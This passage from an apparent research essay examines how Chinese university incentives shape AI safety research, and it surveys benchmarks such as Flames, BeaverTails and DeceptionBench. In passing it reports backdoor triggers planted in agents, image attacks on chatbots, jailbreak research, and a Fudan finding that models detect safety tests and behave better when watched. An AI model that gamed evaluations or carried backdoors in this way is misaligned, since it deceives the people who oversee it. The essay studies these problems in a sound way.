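The best evidence that such incentives affect scientists' choices comes from biology and medicine. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2015) analysed millions of biomedical abstracts and separated papers that studied known relationships between chemicals from papers that proposed new ones. Innovative papers were rarer and more likely to become highly cited. But the extra citations did not make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish, so a scientist who wanted a steady publication record did better by studying known relationships. That risk is an estimate, because published abstracts don't record failed projects.

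In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supported people for at least five years, tolerated early failure and let them change direction. The National Institutes of Health funded specific projects on shorter cycles and was less forgiving at renewal. Hughes scientists produced far more highly cited papers than similarly accomplished scientists with ordinary grants, and moved further into new subjects. They also produced more papers that hardly anyone cited, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. Because Hughes scientists also had more money and prestige, the study can't establish how much the extra time contributed, but it is the closest thing to a test of the 30-month row in the table above.

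Competition can make people hurry even without a contract deadline. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* studied structural biology, where the quality of a finished protein structure can be measured. Scientists completed the most promising projects faster but to a lower standard, apparently because they feared a rival would publish first. Attack papers may have the same problem, since several teams often probe the same few chatbots.

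All three studies concern fields where experiments are slow and papers appear in journals. American researchers also began more novel work after getting tenure, but those data have the same limitation. The penalty for risky work could be smaller in a Chinese computing department, because AI researchers can try a risky idea in a week and drop it. It could also be larger, because reviews there can depend on a list that grades every venue A, B or C, which is rare in biology.

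*Rationalizing Risk Aversion in Science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) gives a theoretical reason why the problem is hard to fix. Evaluators can see results, but they can't see how hard someone worked or how risky the project was. If they reward failure generously, they also reward people who did little work, but if they reward only success, careful people choose safe projects. The model is abstract, but any committee faces the same dilemma when it reviews someone on a six-year contract who has published one paper. The committee can judge better if someone who understands the subject has been reading the candidate's code, notes and failed experiments throughout, but that is much more work than consulting the CCF list.

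## What safety research do Chinese universities publish?

If university rules favour quick safety papers, Chinese universities should be publishing many benchmarks, datasets and attacks. Nobody appears to have counted these. The best figures come from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, which sorts papers by subject rather than by type. Its "robustness" category, for example, includes both papers that break a chatbot's safeguards and papers that repair them. The totals, the subjects and a handful of individual papers give some idea of what universities produce, but not enough to tell whether quick papers dominate.

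### How many papers?

For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia collected published AI safety papers and preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review). Chinese researchers produced six a month on average in roughly the seven months from April 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the next six months, or about 130 in total.

Concordia AI released its latest edition on 14 July 2026, along with a website for exploring the data, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), host Nathan Labenz reported that the database was adding 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, up from "a couple" a month in 2023, and called this more than a tenfold rise. Compared with Concordia's own average of six a month, the rise is eight- to tenfold, assuming Concordia kept the same rules for what to include.

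These totals include papers from companies and state laboratories as well as universities. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. Universities therefore published fewer papers than the totals suggest, but none of these sources includes a separate count for them.

Concordia's definition of safety is also narrower than the Chinese word *anquan*. It counts research on harm from accidents and misuse, and on how well models resist attack. It leaves out the theft of models, data security and autonomous weapons. Most importantly, it counts only research on "frontier" AI, meaning large general-purpose models and specialised models with dangerous uses, such as designing organisms. Concordia set this limit to get a clear and reliable dataset, and acknowledged that it excludes many relevant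 papers on smaller models.

The database's limit to frontier-model research could distort comparisons between quick and slow research. A university group's paper that tests GPT-4 on 5,000 questions counts because GPT-4 is a frontier model, but one that trains fifty small models to find out how deception develops may not, even though universities have the resources for long projects of that kind. The database therefore probably overstates how common benchmarks and attacks are relative to slow experimental work.

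Preprint counts can include papers that no conference has accepted, so the totals don't depend on which venues the CCF grades. But they leave out research that nobody has posted as a paper. In July, Labenz saw a talk near Shanghai's annual AI conference about confining a model's dangerous knowledge to parts that its developer could switch off or remove. He could not find a paper on it anywhere.

### Who publishes them?

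The 2024 report named 11 key research groups, most of them at universities, including Peking, Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The groups outside universities included ByteDance, Microsoft Research Asia and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Nearly all 11 groups were in Beijing or Shanghai.

To qualify, a group needed at least one senior researcher on three or more papers in the dataset. Concordia counted the last two or three people listed on each paper as senior, since they usually guide the work. It dropped five of the 13 groups on its previous list, from October 2023, because they had published too few relevant papers since the start of 2023.

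A team that spent the whole period on one experiment could not have made the list. Concordia then judged the quality of the groups' researchers by best-paper awards and a citation ranking from Stanford University. Eight of the 11 groups had a senior author who had won such an award or appeared in the ranking. These measures are reasonable for a quick survey, though Concordia called them incomplete and slow to reflect recent work. But the list includes only groups that publish often, so a Chinese promotion committee that used it would be counting papers again. For the same reason, the list can't be evidence that the best groups prefer to publish often.

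### Which subjects?

Alignment was the most common subject in 2024. Many of the examples in *The State of AI Safety in China* are training methods rather than tests. Fudan researchers used a process modelled on evolution to make AI agents follow social norms. Fudan and ByteDance researchers each worked on "unlearning", which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worked on using weaker models to correct stronger models' answers. Some training methods take weeks to try and others take years, so the popularity of alignment isn't evidence for or against the prediction about quick papers.

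Attacks were common in the robustness research. Researchers from Peking University and the company behind WeChat planted hidden triggers that made AI agents misbehave while shopping online or using other software. A Tsinghua group and the company RealAI altered images to fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The same Tsinghua group built a team of chatbots to attack systems made of several cooperating agents. Concordia also found benchmarks in several subjects. Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China made a benchmark for the misuse of AI in chemistry, which Concordia filed under "systemic safety" along with watermarks and the detection of faked images.

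Concordia's dataset included little interpretability research, partly because much of that research uses models too small to qualify. One of the few examples came from Ma Yi's group at the University of Hong Kong, which was designing a type of language model whose calculations people could follow mathematically from start to finish. The project is a long one, though Hong Kong's universities have a separate evaluation system from the mainland's.

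Interpretability research has become more common. Labenz picked out two Chinese papers from March 2026. *SafeSeek* looks for the small groups of components inside a model that produce safety-related behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* examines the gap between a model's acceptable answers and what it represents internally. Concordia's newsletter has also covered papers on safe protein models and on AI agents that copy themselves. Labenz thought nearly every paper he sampled had a close American equivalent, but he chose only eight titles from hundreds, so his sample shows the variety of research but not how common each kind is.

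Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has a map of the scientific literature that groups papers into clusters by how they cite one another. In principle, researchers could use it to find subjects that Chinese researchers neglect. A commenter on the newsletter Logogram mentioned in passing that they had found only eight AI safety clusters on the map with a Chinese presence above 10%, but that figure means little without the total number of safety clusters. Grouping papers by citation can also separate ones that belong together. A paper on fooling image classifiers cites other computer vision papers, so it may end up in a computer vision cluster even if it was written as safety research.

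The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, compared Chinese and foreign safety tests in a November 2025 report summarised by AI Safety in China. It found that the tests work in similar ways but cover different topics. Foreign tests put more weight on malicious intentions and severe risks from advanced models, while Chinese tests put more on whether a model's answers comply with Chinese law, policy and values. Two benchmarks can therefore both count as "safety" papers even if only one would help someone worried about losing control of an AI system.

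### Ten university projects

The table lists ten projects that Chinese universities led or collaborated on. They were chosen for variety, so the number of benchmarks in the table is not an estimate of their share of all safety research from Chinese universities. Nobody seems to have surveyed how authors maintained these projects, so the last column gives only follow-up that is easy to identify, such as a revision or a successor. A dash does not mean that a project was neglected.

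| Project | First posted | Type | Venue | CCF grade at the time | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (Peking) | July 2023 | Dataset | NeurIPS 2023 | A | New dataset, 2024 |
| SafetyBench (Tsinghua) | September 2023 | Benchmark | ACL 2024 | A | Version for agents, 2024 |
| Safe RLHF (Peking) | October 2023 | Training method | ICLR 2024 | None | Version for images, 2025 |
| Flames (Fudan, Shanghai AI Laboratory) | November 2023 | Benchmark | NAACL 2024 | B | Unchanged from December 2023 to mid-2025 |
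| Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others (Peking) | February 2024 | Interpretability | ICML 2024 | A | – |
| Language Models Resist Alignment (Peking) | June 2024 | Theory and experiments | ACL 2025 | A | – |
| ChineseSafe (Southern University of Science and Technology) | October 2024 | Benchmark | Preprint | None | – |
| Evaluation Faking (Fudan) | May 2025 | Experiments | Preprint | None | Revised in 2026 |
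| DeceptionBench (Beihang) | October 2025 | Benchmark | NeurIPS 2025 | A | – |
| OpenClaw security framework (Tsinghua, Ant Group) | 2026 | Defence | Online | None | – |

BeaverTails contains about 334,000 pairs of questions and chatbot answers. Human annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 kinds of harm, and compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Safe RLHF, by largely the same team at Peking University, uses these separate comparisons to train one model that predicts how helpful people would find an answer and another that predicts how harmful it is. It then trains a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its predicted harm below a fixed limit. Ordinary training combines the two judgements into one score, so a somewhat dangerous answer can still score well if it is very helpful.

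The two papers are a good example of research published in instalments, with a dataset first and a method a few months later. They earned different credit because the dataset paper went to NeurIPS, which the China Computer Federation (CCF) graded A, while the method paper went to ICLR, which had no CCF grade at the time.

SafetyBench takes relatively few resources to run for a benchmark. It has 11,435 multiple-choice questions, in Chinese and English, about matters such as physical health, privacy and illegal activity. A computer can mark the answers without human judges or a second chatbot. Its weakness is that recognising the safe option in a list is easier than producing a safe answer to an open question. A model might choose the safe option in a question about poisoning and still explain how to poison someone when a user asks in the right way.

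Peking's *Language Models Resist Alignment* is much more theoretical. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, then adjust its behaviour with a far smaller set of examples. The researchers treated training as a form of data compression, in which a model fits the patterns in its data as compactly as it can. In their mathematical model, further training disturbs the fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the original text is a thousand times larger than the set of safety examples, later training should damage what the model learned from the safety examples far more than what it learned from the original text. In their experiments, safety training wore off quickly under further training, as predicted, especially in larger models and those with more original training data.

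This paper first appeared as a preprint in June 2024 and was published at ACL in July 2025, a long delay in AI, where it won a best paper award. Its result matters to anyone who releases a model that other people can retrain. Jiao Tong's points system would have given its first author three points, the same as for any other ACL paper.

Yang Yaodong's group produced that paper, as well as BeaverTails and Safe RLHF. He is the professor whose 14 conference papers Peking University advertised in January. So a group that publishes a lot can also produce theory, though this does little to help a student whose only project is slow.

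The interpretability paper in the table also earned an A. It reports that a model's internal signals can be used to tell what the model thinks different characters in a story believe. Altering those signals changed the model's answers about the characters' beliefs.

ChineseSafe illustrates CAICT's point about content. It contains about 205,000 examples in categories based on Chinese internet rules, including political sensitivity and pornography, and it tests whether models recognise banned words disguised with characters that sound the same. DeceptionBench is closer to the foreign tests. It puts models in about 150 situations from fields such as medicine and education and checks whether they mislead people, including when the models are offered a reward or pressured.

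Fudan's *Evaluation Faking* questions all of these scores. It found that some models recognised safety tests and behaved better as a result. Larger models and those that reason step by step did so more often. In one experiment, giving a model a simple memory made it 2.3 times as likely to recognise the test and raised its safety score by 19%. If that result is general, benchmarks with published questions could become less informative as models improve, even if nobody trains on the answers.

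### What happened to Flames?

Fudan University's language-processing group and Shanghai AI Laboratory released the Flames safety test in November 2023 because they thought existing tests had become too easy. Models were getting very high scores but still giving harmful answers to carefully worded questions.

The team wrote about 2,250 prompts in Chinese and hid the harmful purpose of most of them. To give a made-up example, a prompt might request funny nicknames for a boy who stammers instead of asking how to bully a classmate. The prompts covered fairness, safety, morality, legality and data protection. The morality section included values the team considered specifically Chinese, such as harmony.

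Human annotators then judged the models' answers. In the first version of the paper, the best model, Anthropic's Claude, gave harmless answers 63% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4. The team also trained a small model to score answers so that others could test new chatbots without hiring annotators. This approach took much more work than writing multiple-choice questions and exposed problems that easier tests had missed.

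In mid-2025 Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, checked on Flames and two other Chinese safety benchmarks in *Abandoned?*, published in his newsletter ChinAI. He found that Flames's page on the code-sharing site GitHub had last changed on 11 December 2023, and that its public leaderboard of model scores still showed the results from that time.

The paper appeared in June 2024 at NAACL, a B-ranked language-processing conference, about six months after the last recorded update to the benchmark. A Fudan student who spent the following year testing new models and replacing outdated prompts would have had nothing to add to a list of CCF papers, unless the revisions were big enough for another paper. The timing is consistent with the argument about incentives, but also with a student graduating or the team deciding that the work was finished, and no public record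 shows which explanation is right.

Safety benchmarks need upkeep. Developers may train new models on the published prompts, deliberately or by collecting them from the internet. The Flames scoring model was trained on answers written in 2023 and may misjudge newer chatbots that write differently. A leaderboard without current models doesn't help someone choose between them. But the prompts remain available, so a developer can still run Flames without Fudan's help.

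### The other two benchmarks

SuperCLUE-Safety had a similar history. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking group, released it in September 2023 and last added models to it in January 2024, according to its GitHub page. By the time of Ding's check, the group was updating its other benchmarks every week or so but had published no safety updates. SuperCLUE is not a university department and doesn't need papers to promote its staff, so university incentives can't explain why it lost interest.

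CAICT was the one that regularly updated its benchmark, publishing new results every quarter. For the last quarter of 2024, it attacked seven language models and nine models that handle both images and text to test their safeguards. CAICT does not disclose which company got which score. Its tests also became narrower. The first round, in April 2024, tested whether models showed an "appeal for power" or an "inclination for anti-humanity", but the results for early 2025 covered only hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were true.

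Ding wrote that "abandoned" was probably too harsh, since he might have missed some updates and developers could be running the benchmarks themselves. Chinese companies might also come to rely on foreign safety tests. Even if SuperCLUE had stopped updating its first benchmark, it was still working on the subject. In December 2024 it had published a separate security benchmark with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The benchmark included attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

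CAICT continued testing models this year and invited companies to register for its first evaluations of 2026 (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Its November 2025 report again included hallucination tests, in which all 15 models had hallucination rates above 10%. Ding found no other results from the safety benchmark in the first half of the report (ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*). The same report included a separate evaluation of 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and CAICT rated two of them high-risk. In tests that started from a written request, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

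Nobody seems to have repeated Ding's check on Flames or SuperCLUE-Safety, so their condition in October 2026 is uncertain. Of the three benchmarks, one came from a university and a state laboratory, one from a benchmarking group and one from a government institute. Three cases are far too few to establish that universities neglect their benchmarks more than others do, but they suggest that upkeep is easier for an institution whose regular work is testing.

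Even a good benchmark's results can mislead once they are old. *PACEbench*, a 2025 paper by Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tests whether AI models can break into computer systems. Unlike many earlier tests, which gave the model a single machine with a known weakness, it uses networks where the model has to find the vulnerable machines, combine several weaknesses and get past real defences. The seven models tested could exploit some simple weaknesses, but none could get past defences such as a firewall that screens traffic to a website. The paper concluded that the models available in 2025 did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. Repeating the test on this year's models would be useful to a government or company deciding what to release, but it might not seem original enough for NeurIPS.

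### Does anyone use them?

Developers' publications offer little evidence that they use Chinese universities' safety benchmarks. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The article doesn't say which benchmarks the companies used, but even if every result came from a Chinese university's benchmark, they would cover fewer than one release in 25. Companies may run many more tests in private, and they have a reason to, because Chinese regulators review public AI services before approving them.

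Other researchers have used some of this work. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, used BeaverTails as one of its tests for WildGuard, a model that detects harmful chatbot conversations. A large set of labelled answers stays useful for such tests for years, because an answer that was unsafe in 2023 is still unsafe. Datasets may therefore need less upkeep than leaderboards.

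Citations are a poor way to compare the usefulness of different types of paper. People who run a benchmark normally cite it, often in a single line of a table, but a company that changes its training because of a theoretical result may never publish anything about it. No study appears to compare citations to Chinese safety benchmarks with citations to Chinese safety theory. If one found that benchmarks were cited more, the difference would partly reflect these citation habits.

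The most direct evidence that this research is used comes from work on OpenClaw, an AI agent program that became very popular in China early this year and alarmed the authorities. AI Safety in China reports that Tsinghua and the financial technology company Ant Group published a framework for securing it at five levels, and that the Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool for checking its security. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University found a vulnerability in the program, disclosed it and supplied a patch. A patch protects users as soon as they install it, but researchers earn CCF credit for the work only if they also publish it as a paper.

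## What else could explain the same pattern?

If most safety papers from Chinese universities turned out to be benchmarks, datasets and attacks, the CCF list and up-or-out contracts would be one possible cause. But Chinese regulators also want companies to test their chatbots, academics everywhere are short of computing power, funders have their own preferences, and machine-learning researchers worldwide write many papers of the same kinds. Each explanation predicts a slightly different pattern.

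| Explanation | Where quick papers should be most common | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| University evaluation rules | Departments that give credit by venue | Authors move on once a paper is accepted |
| Regulation | Chinese-language tests of forbidden content | Tests change when the rules do |
| Limited computing power | Groups with the fewest chips, in any country | Plenty of theory, which needs hardly any |
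| Funding | Groups with particular grants or partners | Topics follow the funder's requests |
| Worldwide research culture | Universities everywhere | Little difference between Tsinghua and Stanford |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A student might write a Chinese safety test because companies need one, because the laboratory has only four chips, and because the paper will count towards a degree. The question is whether the evaluation rules have any effect beyond that of the other causes.

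### Question banks for the regulator

According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, a company can legally launch a model in China only after filing it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and meeting the regulator's standards. The current standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

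| What the standard asks for | Figure | Part of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers free of all 31 risks | At least 90% | Main text |
| Questions for testing generated content | At least 2,000, updated monthly | Reference appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, with at least 95% refused | Reference appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, with at most 5% refused | Reference appendix |
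| Keywords for filtering | At least 10,000, updated weekly | Reference appendix |

The main text lists a question bank only as an optional measure. However, the method it cites in the appendix for measuring the 90% requires at least 1,000 questions from the bank for people to check and at least 1,000 for software. A company that wants approval therefore has good reason to build or obtain a bank, even if the standard does not strictly require it.

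Researchers have responded to this demand. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) took its five areas and 31 categories from an earlier version of the standard and tested ten Chinese models. *JailBench* (2025) started from the same requirements and ended up with 40 categories. Jing, Wei and colleagues (2024) wrote in *ChineseSafe* that models' failures on their benchmark create legal risks in China. Researchers also base benchmarks on other countries' rules. *AIR-Bench 2024* tested models against categories from European, American and Chinese rules, and found that no model fully complied with the American or Chinese ones.

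Regulation has clearly influenced what some Chinese benchmarks test, but it also creates demand for other kinds of research. *CHILLGuard* (2026) built a filter for unsafe content using five groups and 31 categories like the standard's. The standard also includes instructions for companies to check their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and lists further training or "unlearning" as possible remedies. This could lead a researcher to start a two-year project on unlearning.

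The timing also fits this explanation poorly. BeaverTails, SafetyBench and Flames all appeared between July and November 2023, before the standards committee published the technical document behind the current standard in February 2024. Their creators may still have guessed from a very strict draft regulation in April 2023 that companies would soon need tests. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how officials softened that draft by July, after scholars and companies objected.

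Eight universities, including Peking, Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, helped draft the 2025 standard. People who already knew how to build question banks may have encouraged the regulator to ask for them, in which case the benchmarks would partly explain the regulation.

Some university tests, such as Beihang's DeceptionBench, cover things the regulator doesn't ask about. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review of government-linked institutes that work on AI safety, an early draft of the technical document mentioned deception and biological weapons as long-term risks. The first draft of the national standard left out long-term risks, and the final list of 31 risks includes neither deception nor biological weapons. Chinese regulation is also an unlikely reason for Tsinghua researchers to attack Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

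The standard also gives academics little reason to publish their questions at a conference, since a test is less useful to a regulator once developers can train on it. Companies can also get questions elsewhere. The China Media Project found a set marketed as a supplement to the standard, partly written by a body that had helped draft the standard. A company following the appendix needs new questions every month, while Flames went at least a year and a half without an update. Regulation can explain why a researcher would write a test in Chinese, but it explains less well why the researcher would publish the test once and not update it. A company could, however, take a published test and update it privately.

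### Four GPUs

AI researchers train and run models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are expensive and scarce. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 and found that they could typically use four GPUs for a few days at a time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that 85% of academic respondents to a 2024 survey had no budget for renting computing power online. The April survey recruited people by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, so it probably reached few researchers at mainland Chinese universities.

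Access to models is also limited. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an American workshop, noted that academics pay to send questions to large commercial models such as GPT-4 but cannot obtain the models themselves, which rules out interpretability work on them. Chinese academics have the same problem with American commercial models, although they can download and examine strong open models from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

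These limits probably push academics towards evaluation. But they would explain a difference between Chinese universities and others only if Chinese universities had less computing power, and the best available figures suggest the opposite. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, recorded the GPUs reported in papers at three language-processing conferences from 2020 to 2025. Of the papers involving China, 30.4% were in the top fifth for reported GPU capacity in their year, the highest share of any country compared. The median paper in 2025 reported the equivalent of four A100s (a common research GPU), which matches the survey.

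Chen and colleagues also found that papers on datasets and evaluation reported GPU capacity well above the median, which is surprising if researchers write such papers because they lack GPUs.

Neither result is conclusive. The Chinese figure includes papers with company co-authors, and papers with industry involvement reported about 85% more capacity than others in the same year, venue and topic. Only 5,360 of the 13,921 papers gave both the type and number of GPUs. A team that built a benchmark by sending questions to commercial chatbots may have used no GPUs of its own, and its paper would then be missing from the comparison. So the figures probably leave out many of the evaluation papers that needed the least computing power, which are the ones this explanation is about.

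American export controls might have made Chinese universities different from universities elsewhere. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but Singer and Sheehan judged in mid-2025 that the effect had been modest, because Chinese buyers had stockpiled chips and Nvidia had designed new ones that complied with the rules. They were writing about Chinese AI as a whole, but a university laboratory may have found it harder to stockpile chips than Alibaba did.

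Limited computing power should encourage theory, which needs no GPUs, as well as benchmarks. If Chinese universities turned out to publish many benchmarks and little theory, degree and contract deadlines could explain both, while limited computing power could explain only the benchmarks.

### Grants and company partners

If funding determines topics, a research group's papers should resemble what its funders asked for. A group whose grant requires a testing platform after three years would produce benchmarks regardless of how the CCF list ranks venues, while a group funded for basic research into how models represent knowledge would not.

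The evidence on whether funding steers safety researchers towards tests is indirect. Applicants for the science foundation's Category A and B awards choose their own subject, so those awards steer them towards tests only through the publication record they need to win one. Applied research programmes could have more influence, because the 2020 measures allow a testing tool to count there without a paper.

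Companies have commercial reasons to want tests. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that they take part in CAICT's evaluations largely because they can show customers a good score. But the company collaborations described earlier produced attacks on AI agents and a defence for OpenClaw as well as a chemistry benchmark. These examples don't suggest that companies want only benchmarks, but they are few and weren't chosen to be representative.

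Funding is also hard to separate from regulation. Ant Group and RealAI, Tsinghua's partner, both helped draft the 2025 standard. If either company paid a university for a test, the university would be doing the work for the money, but the company might be funding it because of regulation.

A better check would start with the acknowledgements in published papers, which usually list grants. Someone could match those grants to the original funding calls and compare how often open-topic calls and calls for tests led to benchmarks. If the rates were about the same, funding would not be the main cause.

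### Universities in other countries

Researchers outside China have also been producing safety papers very quickly. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 250,000 papers on large language models in the two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, nearly 50,000 of them on safety. It then examined three subjects closely: jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards; prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads; and hallucination.

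One study compared 31 benchmarks with 382 other papers, all of them on four well-maintained reading lists. Benchmarks made up 7.5% of the combined total, while 246 of the other papers were about jailbreaks or defences against them. These numbers cover well-known papers on three subjects, so they are a rough guide to the field as a whole, but they suggest that research on breaking and repairing safeguards is popular worldwide.

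Careless benchmarks are common too. Chu and colleagues tried to run all the published benchmark code, and only 39% of the 31 papers had code that worked without changes. Just 6% gave ethical guidance alongside the code, even though some of the benchmarks contained harmful answers. A benchmark's region of origin had no statistically significant association with how often it was cited or with the quality of its code. With only 31 benchmarks, the tests could easily have missed a real difference, so this is weak evidence that Chinese ones are no worse.

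National totals are a poor way to compare universities. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), 95.4% of peer-reviewed Chinese AI papers in 2019 had an academic affiliation, compared with 89.6% in the United States, where 19.2% involved companies. Comparing all Chinese papers with all American ones would therefore partly mean comparing universities with companies, which have more computing power and their own products to test. Companies' safety research is also heavily concentrated in testing and alignment, as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found, even though their staff don't need CCF credit for a degree.

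Singapore and Hong Kong offer better comparisons. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranked institutions by the number of language model papers they published from 2019 to 2024. Companies led at first, but by 2024 the leaders included Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The last two are outside the mainland's evaluation system, so researchers there can evidently publish many papers without it. They have their own publication pressures, and the ranking does not sort papers by type, but they would be a useful comparison group for a study that did.

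Researchers outside the mainland have also written Chinese safety tests. *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) adapted earlier English work and tested five models. One of the nine authors listed Tsinghua as an affiliation. Most of the others worked at LibrAI, a company, or at a university in Abu Dhabi, and one was also at the University of Melbourne. The team wrote that safety research had focused almost exclusively on English. That gap would attract researchers who could read Chinese, wherever they worked.

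The effects of worldwide research culture and Chinese evaluation rules are hard to separate because the rules are partly based on that culture. The CCF gives NeurIPS an A because researchers around the world already value it. If every Chinese university dropped the CCF list, a student who wanted a job in California or at Alibaba would still want a NeurIPS paper. The rules would matter most for students who don't want such jobs, or who would have settled for one good paper if their department hadn't required two.

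### Institutes with different rules

Chinese research institutes that don't award their own degrees could show whether safety researchers make different choices without university rules. Chinese researchers outside universities also build tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory created SALAD-Bench, whose questions cover toxic content, help with weapons, and manipulation, and it runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another state-backed institute, has a similar platform called FlagEval.

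But the Laboratory is not independent of the universities. It developed Flames with Fudan and PACEbench with Shanghai Jiao Tong and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A doctoral student running experiments for a joint project still has to satisfy the university that awards the degree, and may therefore want a quick paper even if the Laboratory is willing to wait three years. The comparison also depends on how the Laboratory judges its own staff, because if it rewards papers at the same conferences, its researchers have incentives similar to those at a university.

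CAICT is a better comparison in one respect, because it can publish test results without writing a conference paper. But testing is part of its job, and it has evaluated AI systems for outside clients since 2018, so its benchmarks are weak evidence of what academics would study without pressure from university evaluations.

The institutions have formal ties as well. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a network launched in February 2025 that includes Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its main purpose is to represent China abroad, and it doesn't appear to test models itself, but people who meet through it may take up each other's topics. A fair comparison would use only papers whose authors all work at an institute and leave out projects that a ministry or customer ordered.

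### What researchers say about their choices

The simplest way to learn why Chinese safety researchers choose their topics would be to ask them, but the closest studies asked about other things. Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews to explain how the new network came about. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and found that 68% wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Those answers don't show why respondents chose their own topics, because a researcher can want the field to do more safety research while working on whatever will get them tenure.

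Neither study includes Chinese safety researchers' own explanations of why they chose their topics. Complaints from Chinese academics in other fields, such as Cai Zhenhua's about archaeology, are not a substitute for those explanations.

Papers give reasons for the work they present. *CHiSafetyBench*, for example, points to a lack of Chinese tests and offers developers a reference for choosing models. These reasons may well be sincere, but authors write introductions to persuade reviewers, and a sensible student would not mention in one that the paper was worth three points towards a doctorate.

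People interviewed may not know how much a deadline influenced them, or may not want to say. It would help to ask about projects they had dropped, to distinguish researchers who abandoned an interpretability project because the computing budget ran out from those who abandoned one because a contract review was eight months away. The interviews would also need to include people who had left the field, since a sample of current researchers would miss anyone whose career ended because of a long project.

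### Which explanations can be separated?

Regulation is the easiest explanation to distinguish from university evaluation rules, because the papers it influences use its categories. Limited computing power may explain why academics evaluate models more than they train them, but the available figures don't support it as an explanation for why Chinese universities would differ from others. Present evidence cannot separate the effect of university evaluation rules from that of funding or worldwide research culture.

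Counting quick papers in a fairly modest sample would help. If they made up 50% of safety papers at mainland universities and 40% at universities elsewhere, a study would need about 385 papers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At the rate Concordia AI's database was growing in mid-2026, a year of Chinese papers should be enough, even without those from companies and state laboratories. The people sorting the papers would have to use the same definitions for both groups, preferably without seeing the authors' names.

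If Tsinghua published the same mix of papers as the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, mainland evaluation rules would probably have little effect on that mix. If mainland universities published more quick papers, but all the extra ones were Chinese-language tests of forbidden content, regulation would be the better explanation. If the extra papers were English-language attacks and benchmarks, from groups with similar computing power and open-ended grants, they would be much harder to explain without the evaluation rules.

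## Have the reforms changed what safety researchers choose to study?

A brief search found no study linking China's evaluation reform to what researchers work on in AI safety, or in AI or computing as a whole. Most research on the reform deals with how much Chinese academics publish and where. *China's SCI-indexed publications* (Liu, 2020) described how China became the largest producer of SCI papers and discussed where evaluation might go next, but it was an opinion piece from the reform's first months, too early to measure any effect. *The role of Web of Science publications in China's tenure system* (2019) examined universities' written tenure policies and concluded that these policies served mostly to increase assistant professors' research output. It did not test whether universities with different policies produced different research.

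The clearest case of a reward steering a researcher's choice of topic is still the professor with 279 papers on crystal structures. Quan and colleagues explained his choice by the cash bonus, which he could earn sooner from these papers than from long projects. Nobody seems to have documented the opposite case in AI safety, in which a researcher gave up a run of quick papers after their department changed its rules.

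### Before and after 2020

Almost no Chinese safety papers on language models date from before February 2020, so it is hard to judge the reforms' effect on that field by comparing earlier papers with later ones. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and even in 2023 Concordia AI found only about six Chinese safety papers a month.

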